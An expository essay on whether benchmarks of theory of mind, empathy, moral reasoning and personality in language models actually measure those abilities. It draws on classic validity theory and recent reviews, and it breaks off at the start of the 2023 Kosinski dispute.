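# The construct validity of socio-cognitive benchmarks for language models

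## What the tests are, and what it means for one to be valid

A socio-cognitive benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, meant to measure a social ability or disposition of a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude). Researchers have written such benchmarks for theory of mind, empathy, moral reasoning and personality, often by adapting tests or theories that psychologists developed for people. Researchers cannot observe these attributes directly, so they infer them from what the model writes. Psychologists call such an attribute a construct. A test's construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting its scores as measures of the construct it names.

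The question matters in practice because organisations now use language models in mental health chatbots and for advice on morally sensitive decisions. *Theory Trace Card* (Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues, 2026) argues that high scores on socio-cognitive benchmarks often fail to predict how systems behave in such settings. The paper uses the term "evaluation-deployment gap" for the difference between how test results lead people to expect a system to behave and how it behaves in use. Whether this gap shows that the tests are bad depends partly on what one means by a valid test.

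### The four kinds of test

Theory of mind means attributing beliefs, desires and emotions to others and using them to explain or predict what they do. Most tests of it for language models use a false-belief task, a story in which a character believes something untrue, followed by a question about what the character thinks or will do. The best-known story dates from 1985, when Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues used it with children. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, describe a version that comes to this:

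> Sally puts a sandwich on the table while Anne watches. Sally leaves the room. Anne moves the sandwich under the couch. Sally comes back.
>
> Where is the sandwich? (Correct answer: under the couch.)
>
> Where will Sally look for it? (Correct answer: on the table.)

The question about the sandwich checks whether the respondent followed the story. The question about Sally matters more, because answering it correctly seems to require distinguishing her belief from the facts.

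Empathy tests mostly score whether a model recognises an emotion or whether its reply suits one. For example, a user might write that her dog died on Sunday and the house is too quiet, and a rater would score how well the model's reply shows understanding of her feelings. EmpatheticDialogues, a widely used benchmark from 2019, rates replies in roughly this way. EmotionBench, from 2024, instead uses "empathy" to mean how a model's own "feelings" change when it reads about a situation.

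A moral-reasoning item might describe somebody who promised to feed a neighbour's cat and then left town without telling anyone, and ask whether that was wrong. The ETHICS benchmark of 2021 collects judgments of this kind. Other benchmarks also described as tests of moral reasoning use quite different tasks. One compares models' answers to utilitarian dilemmas with people's, and another asks models to identify the lesson of a fable.

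To measure personality, researchers usually give the model a questionnaire written for people. The model reads a statement such as "I make friends easily" and picks a number from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). The researcher then adds up the answers to related statements to get a score for a trait such as extraversion. These answers are self-reports, which means the model describes itself and the researcher does not observe the behavior it describes.

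### Four accounts of validity

The term construct validity came out of a committee of the American Psychological Association that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what a publisher should investigate before selling a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, set out the idea at length in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), which starts from four kinds of validation. To study predictive validity, an investigator compares test scores with a criterion, which is some behaviour outside the test that she measures independently and later. For concurrent validity, she makes the same comparison but takes both measurements at about the same time. For content validity, she shows that the items are a fair sample of a defined universe of tasks. She has to study construct validity when no criterion or universe of tasks is good enough to define the attribute, as is normally the case for something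 like empathy.

Later writers added more kinds of validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, also lists face validity (the test looks right at first sight) and ecological validity (the task is relevant to real settings). Convergent and discriminant validity matter more here. Scores have convergent validity if they agree with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity if they do not simply track measures of other constructs.

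Cronbach and Meehl illustrate construct validation with an invented test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed an examination. X can be used to predict sweating without interpreting what it measures, but the claim that it measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, since X might equally reflect academic ambition. X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. This pattern fits current theory about anxiety and does not fit ambition. Cronbach and Meehl call such a system of expected relations, which links constructs to one another and to observable things, a nomological network. The data support an interpretation of a test when they show the relations that the network predicts.

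A network for the Sally item would need similar predictions. Models that answer it correctly should also do well on stories about deception and ignorance, and should respond better than other models to a user who has misunderstood something. Scores on the item should not merely track skill at arithmetic, which would suggest that it reflects general capability. But the 1955 paper defines a construct as an attribute of people, and the networks psychologists have developed since describe how people differ from one another. The same relations may not hold among language models, so researchers have to test them there.

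People who define a trait differently will also disagree about what counts as evidence that a test measures it. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. A finding that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it does not. They also report that many early studies defined empathy as a judge's ability to predict how someone he had briefly observed would fill in a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis showed that such scores depend on how the judge perceives people in general, so they are not evidence of skill at reading a particular person.

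Psychologists have mostly not met this standard for tests of people either. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers use a nomological network to quantify construct validity, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. A questionnaire's long use on people therefore does not establish that it is valid when given to a model.

By the 1990s many theorists saw the separate kinds of validity as parts of one question. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, treats validity as a judgment about what a score means and how people may use it, not as a property of the test itself. He names two threats and says that both operate in every assessment. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out parts of the construct. The Sally item covers a belief about where an object is, so a test made up only of such items omits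 emotions, which the usual psychological account of theory of mind includes. In construct-irrelevant variance, scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. This can make a test too hard for some respondents, as when a poor reader fails a history examination because of its long sentences, or too easy, as when a pupil already knows the passage in a reading test by heart. Both problems can occur with language models. A model may understand the Sally story but lose the point because it wrote a paragraph where the scoring program required one word. The item may also be too easy for a model whose training text contained the story hundreds of times.

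Messick admits that what counts as irrelevant is open to argument. Skill in explaining mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of what a test of broader mathematical competence is meant to measure. Similarly, the model that wrote a paragraph failed to follow instructions, and someone measuring usefulness to customers may well want the score to reflect that failure.

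Messick sorts the evidence under six aspects. The content aspect concerns whether the tasks are relevant and representative. The substantive aspect concerns evidence that respondents actually use the mental processes the theory assumes. The structural aspect concerns whether the scoring fits the structure of the construct; for example, one total should not merge abilities that the theory keeps apart. The remaining three are how far scores generalise across tasks, groups and settings, how they relate to other measures and to behaviour outside the test, and what consequences follow from using them. Messick counts a harmful consequence against validity only if it comes from one of the two threats. If the test described people correctly and the result was still harmful, he treats that as a problem of social policy.

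Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject most of this framework. They define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A claim that a test is valid can therefore be true or false regardless of what evidence anyone has collected. Because a test can correlate with many things it does not measure, they want validation research to study how the attribute affects the scores rather than how it correlates with other attributes.

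The Sally item shows why somebody might insist on this. A two-line program could get both answers right by naming the last piece of furniture in the story when asked where the sandwich is, and the first when asked where Sally will look. The program contains nothing about Sally or her beliefs. Hu and colleagues make the same point with the mirror test, in which an animal gets credit for recognising itself if it touches a red dot on its forehead after looking in a mirror. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera registers a red dot. The robot would pass, but nobody would conclude that it recognises itself or that the test is worthless for animals. Hu and colleagues distinguish whether a model's answers match people's from whether the model computes them the way people do. Debates about theory of mind in language models often treat these as one question.

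The causal definition seems to fall in between. It requires that some capacity to track beliefs produces the correct answers, but it does not obviously require that the capacity works as it does in humans. A model could therefore give a valid score even if it represented Sally's belief very differently from how a person does, but not if it relied on the furniture rule.

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, treats validity as a property of the argument that leads from a person's responses to a conclusion about that person. The investigator writes down the conclusion she wants to draw and the assumptions it requires, then checks the doubtful assumptions. A modest conclusion needs little support, so the claim that a model "can answer stories like Sally's" needs much less support than the claim that it "understands what customers believe", even if both rest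 on the same score.

The four accounts lead to different interpretations of the same finding. Suppose that scores on several hundred Sally stories correlated 0.6, across forty models, with ratings of how well each model handled customers who had misunderstood something. Cronbach and Meehl would count this as part of the network of evidence, and as good evidence if the investigator could rule out the rival explanation that large models are better at everything. Messick would count it too, but would also ask whether the items covered the construct and what happened to customers when firms chose models by this score. On Kane's approach, the finding would be essential to an argument about customer service but irrelevant to one about stories. For Borsboom and colleagues, it would not address the main question, since a correlation of that size could arise without any tracking of beliefs. Their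 standard is the most exact and the hardest to meet. For deciding whether to deploy a system, however, Kane's argument-based approach is probably the most useful of the four, because it shows which step in the argument lacks support.

### Taking the Sally item from answer to conclusion

In the argument-based approach, as Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues apply it to benchmarks, three inferences connect a model's response to a claim about its social ability. Scoring assigns a score to the response, generalisation extends the result from the sampled items to the range of tasks they represent, and extrapolation extends it further to behaviour outside the test.

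Scoring the Sally item rests on three assumptions. The first is that the answer key is right, which means that no reading of the story allows Sally to know about the couch. The second is that the scoring program accepts "the table", "on the table, where she left it" and any other wording of the correct answer, and rejects a reply that mentions both places and commits to neither. The third is that there are enough stories to make luck an unlikely explanation. Because the story offers only two places, a respondent who tossed a coin would answer the question about Sally correctly half the time. On twenty separate stories, the same method would yield fifteen or more correct answers in only about 2 per cent of attempts. If all three assumptions are met, the scoring inference holds, but this does not rule out the furniture rule.

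It might fail at generalisation. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on*, an article from the examinations body Cambridge Assessment, explains that Kane separates a "universe of generalisation", the tasks the assessment might reasonably have included, from a wider "target domain" of all tasks that call on the trait. For the Sally item, the narrower universe could be every short story in which an object moves while somebody is away, whatever the names, the objects, the order of sentences and the wording of the question. Generalising to it requires stories that represent this range, and scores that stay much the same when other stories from the range replace them or when the model answers again. Two hundred stories that all name the starting place first are a poor sample despite their number, because the furniture rule gives the right answer to every one. The rule would give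 the wrong answer to a story in which Sally watches the move through the window.

Extrapolation is the step from performance on the test to performance outside it. Suppose a woman uses an assistant with access to her files. Last night a colleague moved her slides from the desktop to a shared folder, and the assistant has the record of the move. In the morning she writes, "I'll grab the slides from my desktop on the way in." Like Sally, she doesn't know that something was moved while she was away. To be useful, the assistant has to notice, without being asked where she will look, that her remark rests on a false belief, judge that the error matters, and tell her. A score on Sally stories supports a prediction about this only if someone has separately measured how assistants behave in such cases and found that those with higher scores do better. This is predictive validity in the old sense.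 One would also want some reason to think that the relation holds for other users and tasks, since no study can cover them all.

Strength in one of these inferences does not make up for weakness in another. For example, a perfect scoring program and ten thousand well-chosen stories give no information about the slides.

### Reliability, and the ceiling it sets

Generalisation depends partly on reliability, which is the consistency of a measure across repetitions, items or raters. Reliability and validity are easy to confuse because lists of test statistics often include both, but a measure can be perfectly consistent and still measure the wrong thing. The furniture rule, for example, has no theory of mind, yet its reliability across repetitions is perfect because it gives the same answers every time.

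Poor reliability does limit what a validation study can find. In classical test theory an observed score is a true score plus random error, where the true score is the average that one would get over endless repetitions. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores. If the errors in the test have nothing to do with the errors in the criterion, they add to the spread of both measures without adding to the relation between them, and the observed correlation shrinks accordingly:

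observed correlation = correlation between true scores × √(reliability of test × reliability of criterion)

The correlation between true scores cannot exceed 1, so the observed correlation cannot exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Suppose a benchmark has a reliability of 0.80 and the criterion is ratings of real conversations, which have a reliability of only 0.45 because raters agree rather poorly. The observed correlation then cannot exceed √(0.80 × 0.45) = 0.60. A researcher who finds a correlation of 0.30 may report that the benchmark hardly predicts behaviour, although the correlation between the true scores is 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50.

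Reliability also depends on which group takes the test. If the true scores of a set of models have a variance of 64 and the errors a variance of 16, the reliability is 64/80, or 0.80. If the models then improve until nearly all score close to the maximum, the variance of the true scores might fall to 4 while the error variance stays at 16. Reliability would drop to 4/20, or 0.20, and the ceiling on the test's correlation with the same ratings would drop to 0.30. A benchmark can therefore lose most of its ability to predict differences between models without any change to its items.

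The formula fails when the two sets of scores share errors. If one language model grades both the benchmark answers and the real conversations, and it overrates long and polite replies, that bias will raise the correlation between the two sets of scores. The observed correlation may then be higher than the formula allows, for reasons unrelated to empathy.

### Two readings of the gap

When a model scores well on a test and then behaves badly with users, one explanation is that the test mismeasured the construct, and the model never had the empathy or theory of mind its score suggested. The other is that the test measured the construct well, but behaviour in use also depends on things such as the company's instructions to the system, the length of the conversation, and what the user wanted.

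Cronbach and Meehl describe how the Binet intelligence scale first gained acceptance because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' opinions of them. Decades later, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained of his stupidity, psychologists trusted the score over the teachers' judgment and looked for whatever else was affecting his schoolwork or the teachers' opinion of him, such as his personality or study habits.

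A defender of a benchmark could make the same argument about a chatbot. But the intelligence test had by then accumulated much other evidence, and a benchmark published last year usually has not. Without such evidence, "other factors intervened" can excuse any failure. The same two authors insist that nobody can keep claiming that a test reflects a construct when the results are repeatedly negative.

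Which explanation applies also depends on how broadly one defines theory of mind. If it includes acting on what one knows of other people's beliefs, then the Sally stories leave out part of the construct, since an assistant can answer all of them correctly and still let its user go to the wrong folder. If it means only the ability to state what somebody believes, the stories may be a good measure of it, and the failure with the slides has some other cause. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues think this vagueness about the construct is the deeper problem. They propose that each benchmark come with a short document stating which theory it rests on and which parts of the ability it tests.

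A test that mismeasures its construct needs better items. If the test is sound but behaviour depends on other things, better items will not help, and whoever deploys the system has to study those things directly. Cizek argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that the word "validity" has long covered two incompatible concerns: support for what a score means and support for a particular use of it. This distinction fits language models well, because a developer could have good grounds for reading a score as a measure of false-belief reasoning but none for using it to choose a counselling chatbot.

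What a model can do often differs from what it tends to do. The Sally item tests ability. Once luck and tricks such as the furniture rule are ruled out, correct answers show that the model can work out where Sally will look, but not how often it does so when nobody asks. Evidence of a tendency has to show how often the behaviour occurs across the situations that matter, under the instructions the system will have in use. Cronbach and Meehl mention experiments in which people filled in a questionnaire after being told either to tell the truth or to make themselves look good to an employer. They argue that if a passing influence like this changes scores a lot, there are definite limits to reading any one result as the person's typical behaviour. The same caution applies to a model whose answers change with the sentence that precedes the questionnaire.

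Personality is by definition a tendency, so evidence of how a model usually behaves can undermine a personality test more easily than a test of ability. A false-belief score can still be valid if the model seldom uses the skill, but it is much harder to see what an extraversion score could mean if the model shows no sign of extraversion in conversation. Empathy includes both an ability and a motive. Recognising that the woman with the quiet house is grieving is an ability, but psychologists also count concern for others as part of empathy. That concern is a motive to help, and a model's best reply on a test is weak evidence of it.

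## Reviews of what the tests cover

Reviewers can judge a benchmark by reading its paper and items and noting how its makers define the ability, which parts of that ability the items cover, and what evidence the makers offer for their interpretation of the scores. Bean and colleagues did this for benchmarks of every kind, from arithmetic to theory of mind.

### What 445 benchmark papers report

The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, covering machine learning from 2018 to 2024 and language processing from 2020 to 2024. A search of titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then screened out papers that introduced no new benchmark, required media other than text and images, or were mainly about something else, which left 522. In a hand-checked sample of 50 papers, the model kept eight of the nine that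 belonged. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read the remaining 522 and kept 445.

One main reviewer answered a fixed list of questions about each paper. For a random 46 papers a second reviewer answered them too, so that the team could measure agreement. Their measure, the Brennan–Prediger kappa, is 1 when two reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as people who pick answers at random. With k possible answers to a question,

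kappa = (observed agreement − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Mean agreement over 30 questions was 0.524, which Bean and colleagues call moderate. Agreement was much lower on several of the questions used for the main findings.

| Finding | Share of benchmarks | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| The paper defines what it measures | 78.2% | 0.07 |
| The definition is contested (among papers that give one) | 47.8% | 0.32 |
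| At least some tasks are constructed | 40.7% | 0.15 |
| All items come from convenience sampling | 12.3% | 0.12 |
| Exact matching supplies at least part of the score | 81.3% | 0.51 |
| The paper uses statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results | 16.0% | not given |
| The paper offers evidence of its own validity | 53.4% | 0.31 |

A constructed task is one written for the test, such as a fictional conversation followed by questions about what each speaker believes. Convenience sampling means taking items from whatever dataset is easily available. Exact matching gives credit only for an answer identical to the key, which works for a short answer such as "on the table" but not for a reply to someone whose dog has died.

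Some of these percentages are uncertain. Two reviewers agreed only 54 per cent of the time on whether a paper defined its subject, while two people who each said "yes" at random 78 per cent of the time would have agreed about 66 per cent of the time. Errors in opposite directions may cancel over 445 papers, so the share of papers that define their subject could still be roughly right, but it deserves little weight. The figure for exact matching is more reliable.

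The review also gives no separate figures for socio-cognitive benchmarks, so its percentages are not rates for them. The largest group it reports, at 18.5 per cent, tests reasoning. Some of the best-known social tests fall outside the review's scope. Michal Kosinski published his false-belief tests in a general science journal, and EmpatheticDialogues appeared a year before the period the review covers for language-processing conferences.

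The main text reports that 31.2 per cent of papers compare their results with a more realistic setting. The counts in the appendix show that this figure combines 119 papers whose benchmark the reviewers already considered realistic with only 23 that made such a comparison. About one paper in twenty therefore offers direct evidence on whether scores predict behaviour outside the test. The reviewers could not tell whether the other benchmarks predict such behaviour, because they read the papers and ran no models.

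Bean and colleagues end with eight recommendations for people who build benchmarks:

1. Define the ability precisely, say what the definition leaves out, and measure its parts separately.
2. Measure only that ability, and check how far answer format or unrelated skills affect the score.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of the task, including rewordings that are known to trip up language models.
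4. When reusing an older dataset, report its weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions.
5. Check whether models have met the items in training, and keep some items unpublished.
6. Report sample sizes and uncertainty, and show how human raters differ from one another.
7. Study the errors to see whether models fail for want of the ability or for some other reason.
8. Explain why the tasks and the scoring suit the definition and the uses people have in mind.

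The review applies its checklist to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and concludes that it is generally valid for school mathematics but less clearly so for "logical reasoning". It does not apply the checklist to any social test. The last recommendation is to give a reasoned case that the benchmark is relevant to real applications, but the checklist does not require measuring behaviour in those applications. The makers of an empathy benchmark could therefore follow all eight recommendations without finding out whether high-scoring chatbots treat people better.

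### The case that a theory is missing

Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues think that advice of this kind should start with a theory of the ability being tested, because nobody can judge whether items are representative without first saying which parts the ability has. By their account, some benchmarks rely on an everyday word such as "empathy" and have no theory. Others cite a theory without saying which of its parts the items test, or name the parts but not how they relate to one another. In all these cases, it is unclear how far a score generalises to behaviour in use.

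Bean and colleagues' first recommendation already includes listing the parts of the ability being tested, so their disagreement with Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues is smaller than it sounds. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues add that the list should come from a named theory, which other people can look up and dispute. They use three abilities as examples.

Psychologists commonly divide theory of mind into a cognitive part, which concerns beliefs, intentions and knowledge, and an affective part, which concerns feelings and social motives. False-belief stories cover only the cognitive part. Later versions are often made harder with questions about what one character thinks another believes, but these still concern only beliefs. They don't include questions about feelings, such as whether a character will be annoyed that someone moved her sandwich. The tests also don't cover the use of knowledge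 about others' mental states to guide one's own behaviour.

This case is a little overstated. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues count OpenToM, a 2024 benchmark, among the false-belief variants, but Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out in *CogToM* that OpenToM's questions also deal with emotion, desire and intention.

Empathy tests mostly score whether a model recognizes an emotion or a suitable reply. They may not distinguish concern for the other person from personal distress, in which the observer becomes upset and focuses on their own feelings. Suppose two chatbots reply to a woman whose dog has died. One acknowledges her loss and asks whether anybody is with her. The other writes at length about how unbearable the news is. Both replies show an understanding of what she feels, so a rater who scores only that might give them the same mark. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues illustrate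 this possibility with a diagram but give no data on how often it happens.

Tests of moral reasoning adopt different accounts of morality. MoralBench and CMoralEval use Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that moral judgment draws on separate concerns for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. AgentHarm scores how well a model avoids harm. A rival account, the theory of dyadic morality, puts perceived harm at the centre of moral judgment. A test about harm covers most of what matters under the dyadic theory but only a fraction under Moral Foundations Theory, so no one can judge whether it is too narrow without first choosing a theory. This seems to be the paper's best argument. ETHICS is a partial exception because it has separate tasks for justice, duty, virtue, utilitarian reasoning and common sense.

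Even ETHICS draws mostly on Western moral theories, and its data come mainly from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues argue that treating morality as a matter of interpersonal harm hides judgments based on honour or sanctity, which are central in many other societies. If they are right, a model with an excellent score could still give advice that an Iranian or Indian family finds morally obtuse. However, their argument rests on research with people, and the paper does not compare how well any benchmark predicts a model's behaviour with users from different cultures.

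### How a part comes to stand for the whole

The misreading that worries Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues builds up gradually, without any step having to be dishonest. Suppose a theory divides an ability into four equally important parts. A researcher writes items for the part that best fits a short text with a single right answer, and names the benchmark after the whole ability. Other people quote the score under that name and leave out the paper's remarks about what the benchmark omits. Developers who want a better score then work on whatever earns points on the items.

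In an invented example, a model's published score rises from 60 to 95 on the tested part, while its scores on the other three parts stay at 50. Its average over all four parts rises only from 52.5 to about 61. As published scores approach 100, people begin to say that models have reached human level or that the problem is solved. Every published number in the example is correct, but Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, explains that a benchmark can be flawless on every internal numerical criterion and still support the wrong claim.

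A test is saturated when most models score near its maximum. Tong and colleagues found signs of saturation when they gave 22 models, released between 2023 and late 2025, a mixture of established and new theory-of-mind tasks. On the established tasks, average accuracy for most questions clustered between 90 and 100 per cent. The models may have mastered the part of theory of mind that these tasks test, or they may have picked up regularities peculiar to the tasks. In either case, the scores do not measure the parts of theory of mind that the tasks leave out.

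Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues say that people "routinely" mistake part of a subject for the whole. They cite examples but did not count how often it happens. The closest thing to a count, in the appendix to the review by Bean and colleagues, suggests otherwise. Their reviewers judged that the claims in 435 papers stayed within the paper's own definition and that those in 18 did not. (These counts add up to slightly more than the 445 papers reviewed.) The reviewers agreed closely on this question, with a kappa of 0.85. They also recorded more papers that set out to measure part of their subject (253) than all of it (196), though they agreed much less about that.

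Benchmark developers seem to overclaim less than the argument suggests, at least by their own definitions, though a generous definition makes almost any claim fit. The misreading may happen later, when a company's announcement or a buyer's shortlist reduces a paper to one number labelled "empathy". Neither paper studied how companies or buyers read benchmark papers.

### A Theory Trace Card for CogToM

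Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues propose that each benchmark have a short form called a Theory Trace Card. Its four fields cover the theory and its parts, the parts that the items test, the task and its scoring, and the conclusions that a score supports, along with their limits. The paper includes finished cards for several existing benchmarks. The card for Kosinski's tests lists belief tracking and emotion tracking as parts of theory of mind and marks only belief tracking as tested. The tests therefore support the claim that a model can track beliefs in short written stories, but not the claim that it understands what people feel.

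A benchmark with much wider coverage is a harder trial for the form. CogToM, which Tong and colleagues built, contains 8,513 entries from 46 types of task. A card for it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Theory | Theory of mind as the ability to model other people's mental states and tell them apart from one's own. The parts follow ATOMS, a classification that psychologists drew up from tests for young children: beliefs, knowledge, perception, desires, intentions, emotions and non-literal speech. |
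| Parts tested | All seven, divided into 36 narrower abilities |
| Task and scoring | The model reads a short scene in Chinese or English and picks one of four answers. It answers each question five times with the options in different orders. The score is the share of answers that match a key set by human annotators. |
| Conclusions and limits | Scores support claims about choosing correct answers to questions about mental states in short written scenes. The benchmark has no live interaction and consists mainly of multiple-choice questions. Its makers turned several visual tests into text. |

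From this card, a reader can conclude that GPT-5.1, which scored 96 per cent on questions about hidden emotions, is good at identifying what a character in a short scene secretly feels, but not that it will notice when a user is hiding distress, because none of the listed tasks requires the model to notice anything unprompted. Nor does its overall average show that GPT-5.1 "has more than 80 per cent of theory of mind". The theory field gives no basis for weighting the 46 tasks, so the average has no clear meaning as an amount of the ability.

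The card cannot detect shortcuts, which are unintended ways of getting an answer right. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues deliberately do not ask benchmark makers to foresee them all, so the card records how the test should work but not whether it works that way. This limit is serious because *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) cites a result suggesting that models may be able to solve current theory-of-mind benchmarks without explicitly simulating anyone's mental states.

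Filling in a card also takes judgment. EmpatheticDialogues names no psychological theory, so Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues chose the closest one they could find for its card. The card lists compassion among the parts tested, but says that scores support conclusions about "cognitive empathy", which normally means understanding what somebody feels. A reader who stopped at the list of parts would think the benchmark measures compassion. The researchers concede that different people will complete the same card differently, but they consider this useful because it exposes disagreements about theory. That may be true for researchers, but a hospital manager choosing a chatbot is more likely to want one answer.

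The paper reports no trial with readers, and no later experiment appears to have tested whether the card changes how people read a score. An easy test would be to show half of a group of buyers a benchmark score alone and the other half the score with its card, then ask both halves which uses of the model the score supports.

Experience with similar forms gives some reason for doubt. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, note that most schemes for documenting AI tests have remained proposals on paper. They checked the available documentation for 635 benchmarks against their own list of fields and found that the median benchmark had 10.7 per cent of the fields filled in. Software extracts much of this information, so some fields may be blank because the extraction failed. They also interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists, ten of whom raised or discussed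 the loss of detail when people treat a benchmark as a single score. The interviews suggest demand for better documentation, but they do not show that readers who have it draw different conclusions.

### Whether a broader battery closes the gap

Some benchmarks aim for broader coverage. ToMBench, published in 2024, uses eight types of task and draws on the ATOMS classification. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two game-based benchmarks, EgoSocialArena and TMGBench, that include practical jokes, double bluffs and mental states such as suspicion. CogToM has the most task types of the four.

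Broader tests reveal differences in performance that false-belief stories alone would not show. The best models, among them GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, averaged over 80 per cent on CogToM as a whole, and most models scored between 80 and 95 per cent on emotions, desires and non-literal speech. But median accuracy was only about 20 per cent on questions about what another person perceives, although the human annotators agreed on every answer.

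It is less clear what the low score means. With four options, guessing would score 25 per cent, so a median of 20 suggests that models are making a systematic mistake. They may be reporting what is true in the scene when asked what someone else can see, which would be a real failure of theory of mind. But the wording of the items could also be responsible, since tests of perception normally use pictures or real objects. One task, which asks what another person would perceive from a different position, started from only five examples. GPT-5.1 could not produce good new scenes for it, so the team used a script to swap in different nouns, and a hundred items made this way carry little more information than the original five.

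Tong and colleagues also used GPT-5.1 to write scenes for most of the other tasks, then tested it on those tasks. When its answer to an item differed from the annotators', an expert reconsidered the item and revised or discarded it. This may have favoured GPT-5.1, because the team was more likely to change items the model got wrong. The effect cannot have been overwhelming, since the best open models did about as well.

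Tong and colleagues present the wide spread of scores on their new tasks as a strength. The spread helps tell models apart, but it does not show that the tasks measure theory of mind. An item can be hard because it is confusing, and the team invented four of the task types, which lack the older ones' history of use on people. The bilingual design does not settle the cultural question either. Models scored about equally in Chinese and English, but the English items are translations of the Chinese ones, so the comparison changes the language but not the situations.

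More importantly, the study compares models' scores with annotator agreement and the order in which children acquire abilities, but not with how the models treat users. *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025) raises a similar objection to theory-of-mind tests in general, including ToMBench. According to the paper, these tests measure how accurately a model reproduces human answers, but that accuracy doesn't predict how the model will function among people.

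How much an omission harms prediction depends on how strongly the tested and untested parts of an ability correlate across models, which readers cannot learn from the test or its card. Suppose that the way assistants treat users depends on an untested part that correlates 0.8 with ratings of their conduct, and that the tested part is related to conduct only through the untested one. The correlation between test scores and conduct is then 0.8 times the correlation between the two parts. If the parts correlate 0.9, test scores still predict conduct at 0.72, and the omission hardly matters. If they correlate 0.2, the figure drops to 0.16.

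The answer will also depend on how the model is used. Poor performance on questions about what others can see may be harmless in a chatbot for grieving pet owners, who type in all the information it needs, but it could be a problem in an assistant that has to keep track of which of four colleagues can open a confidential file.

### Whether theories of people fit machines

Psychologists often know roughly how the parts of a human ability go together. Children tend to learn first that others may like different things, then that people know what they have seen, and later how beliefs and hidden emotions work. A child who understands hidden emotions will therefore usually manage the earlier steps, so a tester can skip them. Skipping them seems unsafe with language models. Tong and colleagues arranged six of their tasks in the order in which children master them. Qwen-7B-Chat, a small model from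 2023, scored 5, 28, 52, 40, 68 and 71 per cent, so it did worst on what children learn first. GPT-5.1 scored 96 per cent on hidden emotions but 62 per cent on a task about judging whether someone knows about a thing from whether they have seen it.

They take this as a sign that models answer by matching patterns in language, without the grounding in perception that children have. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) likewise doubts that tests valid for people can establish whether a model has theory of mind. If these doubts are justified, a Theory Trace Card has the same problem, because its list of parts comes from human psychology. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues acknowledge that their card cannot determine whether a human framework suits a machine.

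Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, defends starting from theories of human abilities. His main example is reasoning, but the argument also applies to empathy. When people hear that a model has "empathy", they expect from it what they would expect from an empathetic person, and a test built on some other definition would not test those expectations. Following Cronbach and Meehl, he wants researchers to write down how they expect abilities to relate before they build any benchmark, and then to check those relations against models' scores. Adding up scores on many tasks does not replace this check, because the total also has to relate to other abilities as the theory predicts.

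When the prediction fails, either the theory or the test may be at fault. Freiesleben would often suspect the test first, because methods for validating benchmarks are still immature. This is sensible for CogToM. Its reversed order of difficulty may reflect a real difference between models and children, but the tasks that children master early are also the kind that lose most when rewritten as multiple-choice text, so the format could also explain the result. A second set of perception items, written independently by people, would help distinguish the two explanations.

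If the reversal survives such a check, narrow coverage is a worse fault in a test for machines than in one for people, because a high score on one part would no longer be evidence of high scores on the others. Researchers would have to estimate how scores on the parts correlate using data from the models themselves. Freiesleben points out that they can do this more easily than psychologists, since it takes little effort to give the same model fifty more tests, while human volunteers will only take so many.

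## Experiments that alter the test items

Reading a benchmark's items shows which parts of an ability they cover, but not how a model reaches its answers. Researchers can study that by rewriting the items. If a score reflects theory of mind, the model's answer should stay the same when only details such as names or furniture change, and reverse when the social problem is reversed. For example, suppose Sally leaves an object in one place and someone moves it while she is out of the room. A model that always predicts she will look in the original place will still be right if the names change, but wrong if Sally watches the move through the window.

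*Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) relays a warning from psychologists that a respondent may pass false-belief stories by assuming that the character will make a mistake. A test made up only of these stories cannot detect that rule. Scoring each story together with a reversed version addresses this problem. If a model gets credit only for answering both correctly, one that always predicts a mistake scores zero, and one that guesses between two places scores about 25 per cent.

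### The dispute of 2023

In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski posted a preprint arguing that theory of mind may have emerged in language models as a by-product of their training. He had tested them on 40 stories of two kinds. In an "unexpected transfer" story, like Sally's, something moves while the character is away. In an "unexpected contents" story, the character finds a container with a false label. He reported that the best model, a version of GPT-3.5, did about as well as nine-year-old children. He argued that either such models have theory of mind or the tests that psychologists have long used on children do not measure it.

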